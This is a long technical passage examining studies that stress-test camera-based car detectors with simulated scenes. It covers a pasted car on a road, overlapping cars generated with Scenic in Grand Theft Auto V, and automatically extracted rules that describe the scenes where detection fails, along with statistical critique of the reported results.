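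The paper also never states which weights, the numbers a network learns in training, it used. Wu and colleagues had trained SqueezeDet on KITTI, so KITTI weights are a reasonable guess for that network. The description of YOLO as "multipurpose" suggests that its weights came from photographs of many kinds of things. If both guesses are right, the paper compared a network trained on road scenes with one trained on general photographs, and their blind areas may reflect the training photographs more than the network designs.

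### The same test with two classifiers

A companion study, *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, does name its training data. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet. Neither network draws boxes, so they tested only whether it recognised a car. They varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture, this time on a desert road.

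They took 1,000 points from a lattice sequence, which also spreads points evenly. Point i out of m has i/m as its first coordinate, and each further coordinate is the fractional part of i times an irrational number. Because the formula uses m, the tester has to fix the number of pictures beforehand, whereas with a Halton sequence the tester can stop at any time.

Inception-v3 recognised more of the cars than AlexNet, which tended to recognise a car in either lane but miss it in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggested that AlexNet might have been trained on too few pictures of cars in the centre of a road. This is plausible, but the sweep did not test it. The lattice also revealed one failure of Inception-v3 in a region where it otherwise did well.

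They interpolated linearly between the 1,000 points to draw maps, then checked the maps against 300 random pictures. The AlexNet map was wrong on 26 of them and the Inception-v3 map on 52, or about one in six. The borders of a blind area on such a map are therefore approximate, and a smooth map can miss an isolated failure.

Position could also determine whether a simulated car crashed. Dreossi and colleagues connected AlexNet to a model of an emergency braking system that used the camera for obstacles more than 30 metres away and radar for closer ones. The test car approached a stationary vehicle from 45 metres at 27 miles per hour. When the vehicle was in the middle of the road, AlexNet missed it and the system failed to prevent a collision. The system avoided a collision at the same speed and distance when the vehicle was at the right edge. The isolated failure of Inception-v3 did no harm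 because it occurred at about 5 metres, where the system used radar.

### Position or background?

In a sweep over one fixed background, every position comes with its own piece of scenery. A simple model of the detector's score at position p on background b is

score(p, b) = average + effect of p + effect of the scenery at p in b

With a single background, the last two terms always appear together. SqueezeDet may have been weak on cars towards the right of any road, or the Civic may have blended into something in this particular picture. The result may also depend on the car model, since a dark car and a white one stand out against different surroundings. Dreossi and colleagues limited their findings to "this combination of background and car model" and wrote that a comprehensive comparison would need several of each.

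The background can change what a detector returns. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) describe a picture in which YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO, labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the predicted box made no difference. When they also blacked out the background inside the box, leaving only the cat, the network labelled it a cat. Detectors work with rectangles, so they also take in whatever is beside the object.

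The same researchers pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A strong detector of the time found the elephant in some places, missed it in others and once labelled it a chair. They then pasted other objects into 29 images and moved each one in steps of 5 pixels. At 20.6% of the locations, the pasted object substantially changed the detector's boxes or labels for other objects (the score for matching the old boxes to the new ones fell below 0.5). The figure was still 4.5% when they counted only locations where the pasted object covered none of the others.

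Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes, two of which apply directly to the Civic. Pasting leaves abrupt edges that rarely occur in photographs. Networks of this kind also merge neighbouring pixels in a way that makes their output depend on small shifts, so a car may disappear from the output after moving a few pixels and reappear after a few more. This sensitivity could explain an isolated failure, but it is a poor explanation for a cluster of neighbouring failures like SqueezeDet's.

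The 2017 paper describes no step for casting the pasted car's shadow on the road or reflecting the surroundings in its paint. The missing shadow affects every position, so it cannot create a blind spot by itself, but it may matter more where the car is already hard to pick out. Shrinking a sharp picture can also make a distant car crisper than the scenery around it. This error grows with distance, as YOLO's difficulties did.

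The angle of view is also wrong, because the same flat picture of the Civic appears at every position. A car 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side is about 17 degrees off the camera's axis, so a real photograph would show some of its flank. At 40 metres ahead, the angle is only 4 degrees and the error hardly shows. The error is worst for close cars at the sides, and could produce a blind area there even if the detectors have no such weakness on real cars.

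A simple first check would be to mirror the background, leave the car unchanged and rerun the same 1,000 positions. If SqueezeDet's blind spot moved to the left, the scenery would be the likely cause. If it stayed on the right, the car's position or the way it was pasted would be more likely.

A full repeat would pair many cars with many backgrounds. Dreossi and colleagues' tool came with about a dozen of each, enough for about 144,000 pictures at 1,000 positions per pair. At its published speed of 57 images a second, SqueezeDet could process them in about 42 minutes. The tester would also have to report which weights were used, count failures at a stated threshold and give distances in metres. To remove the pasting faults, the tester would need a 3D car lit to match the scene, and photographs of real cars at a sample of the same positions.

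### Later tests of position and distance

No one seems to have published a repeat of the full sweep with a current car detector. The closest recent work on position uses unusual objects instead of cars. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues tested detectors that search for whatever a text prompt describes in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025). They had an image generator replace the one labelled object in each of 179 street photographs with a strange new one, 20 times per photograph. With the prompt "object", the detector Grounding DINO missed 14% of the real objects and 16% of the generated ones.

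Most photographs produced no misses, while a few produced them almost every time, whatever object the generator had put there. Mütze and colleagues conclude that location matters more than the type of object. This is better evidence than the test on the single countryside road, because it covers many scenes and objects. However, each new object took the place of the old one, so we can't tell from these 179 photographs whether the location or the scenery caused the misses.

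The evidence on distance comes from scenes closer to ordinary traffic. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* used 5,000 images from each of eight simulated maps and found that accuracy fell as objects got farther away. Training on larger images (1,280 pixels) helped most with distant objects, which suggests that lack of detail is one cause. But size was not the only factor, since the detector found traffic lights well even though they are small.

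The trend can also reverse at short range. *PaniCar* (2025) placed a phone camera in front of a parked Ford Fiesta with flashing emergency lights on its roof. The average confidence of one detector, Faster R-CNN, peaked at 10 metres. It was lower at closer range, where the lights flooded the image, and also fell towards 30 metres. The results of a distance sweep under one kind of lighting may therefore not hold under another.

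A car's detector has to find an object while there is still time to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tests this with a stop sign, in the CARLA simulator and in a few real drives. It sets the stopping distance at 19 metres for a car travelling at 25 miles per hour, so the detector must reach a confidence of 0.75 before the car gets that close. In some runs detection came too late, and in another the confidence started high and then collapsed.

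## Overlapping cars rendered in Grand Theft Auto V

The Civic stood alone in every picture, so that experiment could not show how well a detector works when one car partly hides another. Fremont and colleagues tested this by training SqueezeDet on ordinary traffic rendered in Grand Theft Auto V, then running it on scenes from a short Scenic program that puts one car partly behind another. When they replaced 5% of the training images with such overlap scenes and retrained the detector, its precision on overlapping cars rose by about six points and its scores on ordinary traffic stayed the same.

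The improvement is probably real, but it is weaker evidence about overlap than it looks, because the overlap scenes also differed from the ordinary traffic in other ways. A second experiment, in the paper's appendix, removes most of these differences. In that experiment, the detector's main fault was failing to detect cars.

### Six lines of Scenic

A Scenic program is mostly a list of objects, and whatever the tester leaves out takes a default value. A plain `Car` stands at a random point on the road, faces the way traffic flows there, and has a random model and a colour drawn from statistics on real cars. The overlap program needs only six lines, shown here in the syntax of the 2020 version:

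| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `from scenic.simulators.gta.model import *` | Loads the game's cars and a map of its roads |
| `wiggle = Range(-10 deg, 10 deg)` | Defines a random angle of up to 10 degrees either way |
| `ego = Car with roadDeviation wiggle` | Places the vehicle that carries the camera, turned from the road direction by that angle |
| `c = Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)` | Places the near car somewhere in view, with a new random angle |
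| `leftRight = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(1.25, 2.75)` | Picks left or right, and a distance of 1.25 to 2.75 metres |
| `Car beyond c by (leftRight, Range(4, 10)), with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)` | Places the far car behind the near one, shifted to that side |

Scenic draws each random quantity once, so without `resample` all three vehicles would deviate from the road by the same angle. The word `beyond` positions the far car relative to the near car, with one axis along the camera's line of sight to the near car. The far car is therefore 4 to 10 metres behind the near car, as seen from the camera, and 1.25 to 2.75 metres to one side, even if the road bends or the near car is off to the left.

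Scenic also has to compute a car's properties in the right order. It must fix the car's position before its heading, because the direction of traffic differs from place to place. If a tester asks for a car half a metre from the kerb, the position of the car's centre depends on its width, which depends on the model. Scenic works out the order itself, whatever order the tester wrote the properties in, and stops with an error if the dependencies are circular.

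None of the six lines requires the cars to overlap in the image. That depends on the geometry. Suppose both cars are 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and the camera looks at them exactly from behind from a height of 1.5 metres. The near car is 20 metres away and the far car 7 metres beyond it. The sideways offset then decides how much of the far car is hidden:

| Sideways offset | Share of the far car hidden | IoU of the two whole-car boxes |
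|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 48% | 0.21 |
| 1.75 m | 20% | 0.08 |
| 2.25 m | 0% | 0 |

Cars at an angle look wider, so many draws overlap more than this, but some of the "overlap" scenes probably contain no overlap at all. In other scenes, the near car can hide the far one completely. For example, a car 6 metres from the camera completely hides a car of the same size that stands 10 metres beyond it and 1.25 metres to the side. Scenic still treats the hidden car as visible, because it ignores obstacles and checks only whether any part of the car's outline lies within the camera's range and field of view. Such draws should be rare, but each one that stays in the test set adds a car that no detector could find.

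### Throwing out impossible scenes

Some draws are physically impossible. For example, two cars 4.5 metres long would intersect if the far one stood only 4 metres beyond the near one and 1.25 metres to the side. Scenic's built-in conditions exclude such scenes by requiring every object to lie within the permitted area (here the road), intersect no other object, and be visible from the camera in the sense just described. The tester can add other conditions with the `require` statement.

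Scenic discards any draw that breaks a condition and starts again, a method called rejection sampling. This gives exactly the original distribution restricted to the valid scenes. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, the accepted values are uniform between 0.5 and 1.

Rejection can also change how often a feature appears, even if no condition restricts it. On a narrow road, a sideways offset of 2.75 metres often puts the far car past the road's edge, so Scenic rejects more draws there than on a wide road. Wide roads are therefore more common in the finished overlap scenes than on the game's map.

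A tester can also require a condition only part of the time. With `require[0.5]`, the software enforces the condition with a probability of 0.5. Fremont and colleagues state that the condition then holds with a probability of at least 0.5. That is right if the software decides once per scene whether to enforce it. If it decided again after every rejected draw, a condition that holds in 10% of draws would hold in only 18% of the finished scenes, because draws are rejected less often when the condition is not enforced.

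Rejection sampling wastes draws. If one draw in 200 is valid, the software needs 200 on average to produce a scene, and if the conditions contradict each other, it never finishes. In the experiments, reasonable programs needed several hundred draws at most. To reduce the waste, Scenic removes positions that are certain to fail before it starts sampling, a step called pruning. This doesn't change the distribution of finished scenes, because rejection would have removed those positions anyway.

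The simplest pruning uses the car's size. If a car's outline is at least 0.9 metres from its centre on every side, the centre can't be within 0.9 metres of the road's edge. On a road 7 metres wide, that leaves a strip of 5.2 metres and saves about a quarter of the draws. Scenic can also use the directions of roads. If a program specifies two cars that face each other at most 50 metres apart, Scenic can drop every stretch of road with no opposing traffic within 50 metres. For three lanes of dense traffic, it can drop roads that are too narrow, except where another road is close enough to hold some of the cars. Together these methods cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more in some programs.

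The 2020 version also covers moving scenes, for which Fremont and colleagues added a rule based on speed. A car with a top speed of 15 metres per second that has to reach a junction within 10 seconds must start no more than 150 metres away.

Pruning requires the software to analyze the program before running it. In the journal version, Fremont et al. explain that Scenic first turns the program into a graph whose nodes are random expressions, each linked to the expressions it depends on. The software searches this graph for known geometric patterns, replaces them with pruned versions, and then draws values from the bottom up. To make this analysis possible, Scenic doesn't allow a still scene to branch on a random value, as in "if the car is red, add a truck", so it is less flexible than an ordinary programming language.

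Placing the cars correctly requires an accurate map. Grand Theft Auto V provides no map that a program can read, so Fremont and colleagues made one from a bird's-eye picture of the game world. They turned the roads white and everything else black, found the kerbs with edge detection, and estimated the direction of traffic from pairs of kerb points on opposite sides of a road. The map was imperfect, so some cars ended up on pavements or central reservations. The researchers removed those images by hand, so the final set depends partly on their judgement.

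### Replacing 5% of the training images

For ordinary traffic, Fremont and colleagues used *Driving in the Matrix*, the collection of game images by Johnson-Roberson and others, who let the game's own software drive and took screenshots at intervals. Fremont and colleagues chose it because detectors trained on it were known to work well on photographs. They also wanted a dataset they had not designed themselves, since improving on their own weak baseline would have been less impressive.

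They trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 randomly chosen Matrix images and tested it on 200 others, as well as on 200 images from the overlap program. Training ran for 5,000 steps of 20 images each, or about 20 passes through the training set. They then replaced 250 of the 5,000 images with overlap scenes and trained again. The total stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the kind of images and not from their number. They repeated the training eight times with different random selections and averaged the results:

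| Training images | Matrix precision | Matrix recall | Overlap precision | Overlap recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Matrix | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 4,750 Matrix, 250 overlap | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

The paper doesn't define the ± values, which matters for a gain of 6.1 points. If they are standard deviations over the eight runs, the standard error of the gain is

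√(6.1² / 8 + 3.2² / 8) ≈ 2.4 points

If the reported uncertainties are standard deviations across the eight runs, the gain is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance. If they are standard errors, the standard error of the gain is 6.9 points and the result could easily be noise. They are much more likely to be standard deviations, since a standard error of 6.1 over eight runs would mean that single runs typically differed from the average by about 17 points. Even then, the rise in recall from 65.7 to 67.3 is only about one standard error, so it could be chance.

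The appendix repeats the comparison with average precision, which rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2 on the overlap images and barely changed on the Matrix images (36.1 before and 36.0 after). Average precision covers all thresholds, so it would not have risen if retraining had only lowered the confidence of all boxes. That would raise precision, because fewer boxes would pass the threshold, without making the detector better. The gain of 4.1 points is also clearer than the gain in precision, at more than four standard errors if the ± values are standard deviations.

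Two smaller weaknesses affect the scores. For each run, the researchers saved ten versions of the network near the end of training and kept the one with the highest sum of precision and recall. They don't mention using separate images for this choice. If they used the test images, all the scores are slightly too high, though probably by similar amounts before and after the replacement. All eight runs also used the same test images, so the ± values don't include how much the scores would vary with a different set of 200 scenes.

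### Surplus boxes or missed cars?

The baseline's precision was much lower on the overlap images (62.8) than on the Matrix images (72.9). Fremont and colleagues concluded that the network was drawing lower-quality boxes around overlapping cars. The baseline's recall was far higher on the overlap images (65.7) than on the Matrix images (37.1). They suggested this was because every overlap image has exactly two cars, while a Matrix image can have many.

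For every 100 cars in the overlap images, the baseline found about 66 and drew about 39 incorrect boxes. After the replacement, the retrained detector found only one or two more cars (about 67) but drew only about 30 incorrect boxes. These counts are approximate because the paper averages precision and recall over images instead of pooling all the cars.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that the detector learned to draw tighter boxes. Tightening a loose box removes one incorrect box and one missed car, but here the number of incorrect boxes fell by far more than the number of missed cars. Most of the improvement must have come from boxes that disappeared, such as duplicates, boxes where there was no car, or loose boxes that the retrained network no longer drew.

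Something other than overlap may have caused those surplus boxes. The Matrix and Scenic images came from the same game, but different programs chose the roads, traffic, camera position and weather. A detector trained only on Matrix images had never seen a Scenic image. The 250 new images introduced overlapping cars along with everything else typical of Scenic images. Replacing 250 images with ordinary, non-overlapping Scenic scenes might also have removed many of the surplus boxes, but the main experiment did not include that control.

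A difference in labelling could have the same effect, if the boxes in one collection enclose whole cars and those in the other enclose only the visible parts. Even a few hundred images with the new kind of box could teach the detector that convention.

The appendix experiment deals with both problems, because it uses Scenic for all its images. Fremont and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes with two cars placed independently in view, and 1,000 with the overlap program. Some of the ordinary pairs overlapped by accident, but much less on average. They trained SqueezeDet on different mixtures with the same total number of images, again with eight runs each, and tested it on 400 images of each kind:

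| Share of overlap scenes in training | Two-car precision | Two-car recall | Overlap precision | Overlap recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 94.6 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 |
| 10% | 95.3 ± 2.1 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 93.9 ± 2.5 | 86.9 ± 1.7 |
| 20% | 96.5 ± 0.7 | 96.0 ± 0.6 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 89.7 ± 1.4 |
| 30% | 96.5 ± 0.9 | 96.5 ± 0.6 | 96.0 ± 1.6 | 90.1 ± 1.8 |

Overlap lowered recall more than precision, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Without overlap scenes in training, recall was almost 14 points lower on overlapping cars than on ordinary pairs, while precision was only about two points lower. For every 100 cars in the overlap images, the detector missed about 18 and drew about five incorrect boxes. Training on 30% overlap scenes cut the misses to about 10. Most of this improvement came from the first 20%, and the last increase in overlap scenes raised recall by only 0.4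 points, well within the noise.

This comparison is the better evidence of how overlap affects a detector. Both test sets have two cars per picture and come from the same generator, so the gap in recall is mostly due to how the cars are arranged. Some of the gap may come from car size, because the overlap program always places one car behind the other, which makes the farther car look smaller. The surplus boxes in the main experiment probably came more from the switch from Matrix to Scenic images than from overlap.

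The scores in the appendix are also slightly inflated, because Fremont and colleagues took the maximum precision and recall that each run reached between steps 4,000 and 5,000. If they took the two maxima separately, no single version of the network may have reached both. Taking maxima could raise every row by a point or so, but it is very unlikely to explain the eight-point difference in recall between the top and bottom rows.

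Both experiments used only images from the game. They show that a detector trained on few scenes with overlapping cars misses such cars, and that adding more of these scenes to its training set improves detection in similar game scenes. Because no photographs were used, the experiments don't show whether a detector trained on photographs has the same weakness, or whether the extra game scenes would help it on a real road.

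### Why overlap is hard

A partly hidden car is harder to detect, most obviously because less of it is visible. It may show one rear light and no number plate, and the rectangle around it also contains part of another car, with its own lights and windows. The network has to assign these parts to the right car and, if the labels cover whole cars, estimate where the hidden side ends.

SqueezeDet places nine anchors at each of 1,672 grid centres, which are about 17 pixels apart on a KITTI image. If two distant cars have almost the same centre and shape in the image, the same anchor fits both best. That anchor can represent only one car, so SqueezeDet has to assign the other to an anchor that fits less well.

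Non-maximum suppression can then delete a correct box even after the network has found both cars. Take two boxes of the same size, 100 pixels wide, with one shifted 30 pixels to the right. They share 70 pixels of width and together cover 130, so

IoU = 70 / 130 ≈ 0.54

With a suppression threshold of 0.5, the software keeps the box with the higher score and deletes the other, even though both fit their cars perfectly. For boxes of equal size, this happens whenever one is shifted sideways from the other by less than a third of their width.

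Raising the threshold to 0.7 would keep the second car's box in this example, because a box would then be suppressed only if it were shifted by less than 18 pixels. But it would also keep more duplicates. For example, a second box on the same car, 25 pixels off, has an IoU of 0.6 with the correct one, so a threshold of 0.5 removes it but 0.7 leaves it as a false positive. The rule uses only boxes and scores, so it can't distinguish a duplicate from a second car in the same place.

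The missed cars in the Scenic experiments seem to have resulted mainly from the boxes and scores that the network produced, rather than from suppression. In the example with the near car at 20 metres, the far car was 48% hidden, but the IoU of the two boxes was only 0.21 because the far car's box is smaller and much of it sticks out to the side. Fremont and colleagues' chart of overlaps in their training scenes runs only from 0 to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, suppression would therefore rarely delete a well-placed box, though it could delete one that had drifted towards the near car. Retraining also removed almost half of the misses without changing the suppression rule.

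Suppression matters more in a queue of distant cars. Suppose the near car is 50 metres away and the next is 6 metres behind it and half a metre to the side. With the same car sizes and camera height as before, the IoU of their boxes is 0.53, so a threshold of 0.5 would delete one box. The overlap program never generates this scene because its smallest sideways offset is 1.25 metres. A test of suppression would need a different program, with smaller offsets and larger distances.

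### Detectors without a suppression step

SqueezeDet needs suppression because its training lets it return several boxes for one car. Some newer detectors learn to return only one. The best-known early example is DETR, which researchers at Facebook presented in 2020. It has a fixed number of output slots, 100 in the original version, and each slot returns either a box with a class or "no object".

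During training, the software pairs each real object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairs so that boxes and classes match as well as possible overall. It trains the remaining slots to output "no object", even if their boxes fit a car well, so the network learns not to produce duplicates.

The two boxes from before, 100 pixels wide and 30 apart, show what this does for overlapping cars. Call the left car A and the right car B, and suppose that two slots both return boxes close to A. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the software maximise the total IoU:

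| | IoU with car A | IoU with car B |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, 5 pixels to the right of A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Slot 2, 10 pixels to the left of A | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Slot 1 is the best match for both cars, but it can be paired with only one. Pairing slot 1 with A and slot 2 with B gives a total of 1.33. Pairing slot 1 with B and slot 2 with A gives 1.42, so the software selects that pairing. Training then moves slot 1 towards B, and after enough steps the network returns one box for each car. Both boxes are kept despite their IoU of 0.54, because nothing deletes boxes for overlapping.

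Later detectors in the DETR family keep this one-to-one matching, and the YOLO family adopted a version of it with YOLOv10 in 2024. During training, YOLOv10 has two sets of outputs. One allows several boxes per object, which gives the network more examples to learn from, and the other allows a single box. Only the single-box outputs are used after training. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, which are still common in driving research, normally use suppression.

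Dropping the suppression step removes one cause of missed cars, but the hidden part of a car is still missing from the image. The change should help most in dense queues, where true boxes overlap heavily. It may make little difference for pairs like those in Scenic's overlap program, because their boxes seldom overlap enough for suppression to delete one at a threshold of 0.5.

On the KITTI benchmark, even a leading method, ViKIENet from 2025, has an average precision almost five points lower at the hard level than at the moderate one. Both levels have the same minimum box height, so the difference comes from cars that are more heavily occluded or cut off by the image border. The hard level also includes all the easier cars, on which the method does well, so the drop is substantial. But the benchmark doesn't separate occlusion from truncation, and its ranking isn't limited to camera-based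 detectors, so this is only indirect evidence of how occlusion affects those detectors.

A direct test would take fairly little work. Scenic also works with CARLA, so a tester could adapt the overlap program to that simulator and use the scenes to test detectors with and without suppression. Ordinary two-car scenes would serve as the control, as they did in the appendix experiment. The tester should also record the distance to each far car and how much of it is visible, to distinguish cars missed because they are hidden from those missed because they look small.

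## From one wrong detection to rules that describe the failing scenes

Fremont and colleagues suspected that overlapping cars would be hard to detect, so they could write a program to generate such scenes and test the detector on them. Often, though, a tester has only an image on which the detector failed and doesn't know why. The cause could be the car's model, colour, distance or angle, or the background. Two studies with scenes from Grand Theft Auto V tried to identify the features responsible, and in both the detector had trouble with cars close to the camera.

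### Nine variations on one image

Fremont and colleagues started from an image of one car, seen from behind at a slight angle. Their SqueezeDet, trained on 4,000 game images with one to four cars each, reported three cars. One of the three boxes was correct, so precision on this image was 33.3% and recall was 100%. They then wrote nine Scenic programs that kept some features of the scene and varied others, and generated 150 images from each:

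| Variant | What changed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and colour | 80.3 | 100 |
| 2 | Background | 50.5 | 99.3 |
| 3 | Small random changes to position, heading and colour | 62.8 | 100 |
| 4 | Position, but staying close to the camera | 53.1 | 99.3 |
| 5 | Position without limits, but at the same apparent angle | 58.9 | 98.6 |
| 6 | Both position and angle, without limits | 67.5 | 100 |
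| 7 | Background, model and colour | 61.3 | 100 |
| 8 | Position, but staying close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4 | 100 |
| 9 | Model, with the car staying close | 58.6 | 100 |

Recall never fell below 98.6%, so the detector almost always found the car. It failed by drawing extra boxes. A precision of 50% means one extra box for each correct one.

Changing the model and colour raised precision the most and changing the background raised it the least. But it's misleading to compare these figures with the original 33.3%. Fremont and colleagues picked this image because the detector had failed on it, so almost any change was likely to help, even an irrelevant one. It is safer to compare two variants that differ in only one respect:

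| Feature | Variants compared | Precision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and colour, on varied backgrounds | Original car (2), other cars (7) | 50.5, 61.3 | 10.8 |
| Model, among close cars | Original model (4), other models (9) | 53.1, 58.6 | 5.5 |
| Angle, at any distance | Original angle (5), any angle (6) | 58.9, 67.5 | 8.6 |
| Angle, among close cars | Original angle (8), any angle (4) | 52.4, 53.1 | 0.7 |
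| Closeness, at the original angle | Close (8), any distance (5) | 52.4, 58.9 | 6.5 |
| Closeness, at any angle | Close (4), any distance (6) | 53.1, 67.5 | 14.4 |

Fremont and colleagues don't discuss the effect of angle among close cars or the effect of closeness at any angle, but both can be worked out from their figures if variant 4 let the angle change freely. They concluded that car model, closeness and angle all contribute, but they left the car model out of their later, broader scenarios because it had less effect among close cars.

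With 150 images per variant, some of these differences could be chance. If precision on single images scatters by about 30 points around its average, the standard error of a difference is

√(30² / 150 + 30² / 150) ≈ 3.5 points

By that measure, the effects of 14.4, 10.8 and 8.6 points are probably real, while those of 6.5 and 5.5 points are doubtful. Closeness therefore has the largest effect, and angle seems to make little difference once the car is close.

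Fremont and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their ranking of the background as the least important feature. Variants 1 and 7 both change the car's model and colour, and variant 7 also changes the background. Precision was 80.3% on the original background and 61.3% on varied ones. Other cars were apparently easy to detect against the original background, so part of the improvement in variant 1 came from the background rather than the new cars. Variant 7 kept only the car's pose relative to the camera from the original image, and precision was still about 22 points below the 83.1% that the same detector reached on general test images with one to four cars. This suggests that the pose itself was hard.

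The surplus boxes may appear because a close car is large in the picture. Its rear or side alone can be as large as a whole car farther away, so the network may put a separate box around each part. Non-maximum suppression would not necessarily delete these boxes. A box around 45% of the car's area has an IoU of 0.45 with the box around the whole car, so it would survive a suppression threshold of 0.5.

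Close cars may also have been rare in training. If a program places cars uniformly over a field of view 50 metres deep, only (9/50)², or about 3%, are within 9 metres (ignoring the shape of the road). Fremont and colleagues also blamed a gap in the training set, and adding close cars to it later improved the detector's precision.

### How software finds a rule

In the nine-variant study, people chose each new variant after looking at the previous results. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated this search in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*. They trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from the game and wrote Scenic programs for four difficult situations. For each program, they generated 950 images to extract rules from and another 950 to test the rules on. They labelled an image correct if the detector's F1 score on it was above 0.8, and incorrect otherwise.

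The software looked for patterns in a table rather than in the pixels. The table had one row per scene, listing the weather, the hour, and the model, colour, heading and position of each car. Kim and colleagues added calculated columns, such as the distance between the camera car and the other car, and fixed the camera's position and heading within each situation. The table thus described each image of 1920 by 1200 pixels with a few dozen numbers at most, and with 16 in the simplest situation. There was no guarantee that such a coarse description would contain any pattern.

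One of their methods was a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the scenes into two groups by a threshold on one feature. It chooses the split that makes the groups as uniform as possible. For a group in which a share p of the scenes fail, a common measure of how mixed it is, called Gini impurity, is

impurity = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose 35 of 100 scenes fail, for an impurity of 0.455. Splitting at a distance of 9 metres gives 20 close scenes with 16 failures and 80 distant ones with 19. The average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to 0.354. Splitting at noon gives 50 morning scenes with 18 failures and 50 afternoon scenes with 17, and impurity hardly changes. The tree therefore splits by distance first, then looks for the best split within each group. The conditions along a path from the top of the tree to a final group form a rule.

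Their other method, anchors, starts from a single scene and looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same. If the scene shows, for example, a certain car model 7 metres away in the rain, the software might keep the car model and the short distance, vary everything else many times, and check whether the prediction is still "failure". If it nearly always is, the two conditions form an anchor.

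Rendering every variation in the game would have taken too long, so Kim and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from the table whether the detector would fail. The anchors therefore describe the forest's predictions, and they can be wrong about the detector wherever the forest is wrong.

Both methods treat the detector as a black box, but Kim and colleagues also tried versions that use its inner workings. For each image, they recorded which neurons in one of SqueezeDet's layers were on, then used a decision tree to find one on/off pattern typical of successes and another typical of failures. They split the successes by whether they matched the success pattern and the failures by whether they matched the failure pattern, then extracted rules for each smaller group. They hoped that images that activate the network in the same way would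 also share visible features.

Adding the neuron patterns helped somewhat with rules for success. In one situation, they raised the success rate under the best rule from 84.3% to 89.4%, but in the other three the gain was about one percentage point. For failures, the patterns lowered the result in five of eight comparisons, perhaps because each pattern fitted at most 27.6% of the failed images. Gopinath, a co-author of the SqueezeDet study, has since taken the idea further with Lungeanu and Mangal by extracting readable features from a network's activations to help with testing and debugging. They describe the evidence from their two case studies as initial.

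To check a failure rule, Kim and colleagues wrote it back into the Scenic program. The program for a car crossing a traffic island originally allowed distances of 5 to 20 metres and all 14 car models. The refined program allowed distances up to 8.84 metres and a single model, and restricted one map coordinate. They generated 500 new images from each refined program and counted the failures again. This is a good test because the new scenes were not used to derive the rule.

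### What the failure rules contained

These are the rules that produced the highest failure rates:

| Situation | Rule for failure | Failure rate before | Failure rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car crosses a traffic island | Model PRANGER, within 8.84 m, map coordinate x at most −200.76 | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| 2. One car hides another at a T-junction | After 7:30, any weather except "neutral", first car closer than 11.3 m | 27.7% | 44.9% |
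| 3. Three cars merge, with the sun rising ahead | "Neutral" weather, before 8:00, first car's heading at most 218°, little red in the third car's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| 4. Four cars, one cutting in and one over the middle line | A particular model for each of three cars, and limits on the colours of two | 10.4% | 57.3% |

With 500 images, the standard error of each new rate is about two points, so these increases are far too large to be due to chance. Anchors without neuron patterns produced the best rule in three of the situations, and a decision tree with neuron patterns produced the best one at the T-junction. Kim and colleagues write that all four versions of their method helped to narrow down the failures, but two of the 16 results were slightly below the original failure rate. One of them, from a rule for the scenes with four cars, was 9.9%, compared with the original 10.4%.

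The traffic island rule was unexpected because it links failure to one car model at close range, where the car looks large and one would expect a detector to do best. PRANGER is the game's internal name for a park ranger's off-road vehicle. Scenic measures distance between the centres of the cars, so at 8.84 metres the gap between two 5-metre cars, one behind the other, is less than 4 metres. The best rule for success required a map coordinate that, from this camera position, put the other car more than 11 metres away. The program kept the whole car within the camera's field of view, so cars cut off at the side of the picture do not explain the result.

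This agrees with what Fremont and colleagues found, and the fault may be the same. When a scene has only one car, one extra box is enough to fail the image. However, the two studies are not independent, because both trained SqueezeDet on images from the same game and they shared some researchers.

Because the camera never moved, the rules from the traffic island cannot separate the effect of the car's position from that of its background, as was also the case with the Civic on a single road picture. A condition such as "x at most −200.76" also has no meaning on any other road.

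A condition in a rule is not necessarily a cause of failure. At the T-junction, the failure rule and the best rule for success both required a time after 7:30 and weather other than "neutral". The success rule differed only in requiring the first car to be at least 11.3 metres away and to be one of eight models. So the time and weather conditions don't separate failures from successes in those scenes, and they appear in the failure rule because the tree split on them before it split on distance.

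Nobody seems to have repeated either study with a current detector. Newer detectors also depend strongly on distance, but the failures researchers describe often involve distant objects. In one of the real drives with a stop sign in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, for example, a person partly hid the sign and the detectors recognised it too late. Such failures don't show whether newer detectors also have trouble with close cars.

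### How many failures the rules cover

Kim and colleagues described their rules as both general and precise, and in support reported a "feature space coverage" of 0.692 for the failure rule at the traffic island and between 0.871 and 0.956 for the others. These values cannot be the share of scenes that match each rule. If 69.2% of the scenes at the traffic island matched and 87.2% of those failed, at least 60% of all scenes there would fail, but only 34.7% did. The same calculation gives a contradiction in the other three situations.

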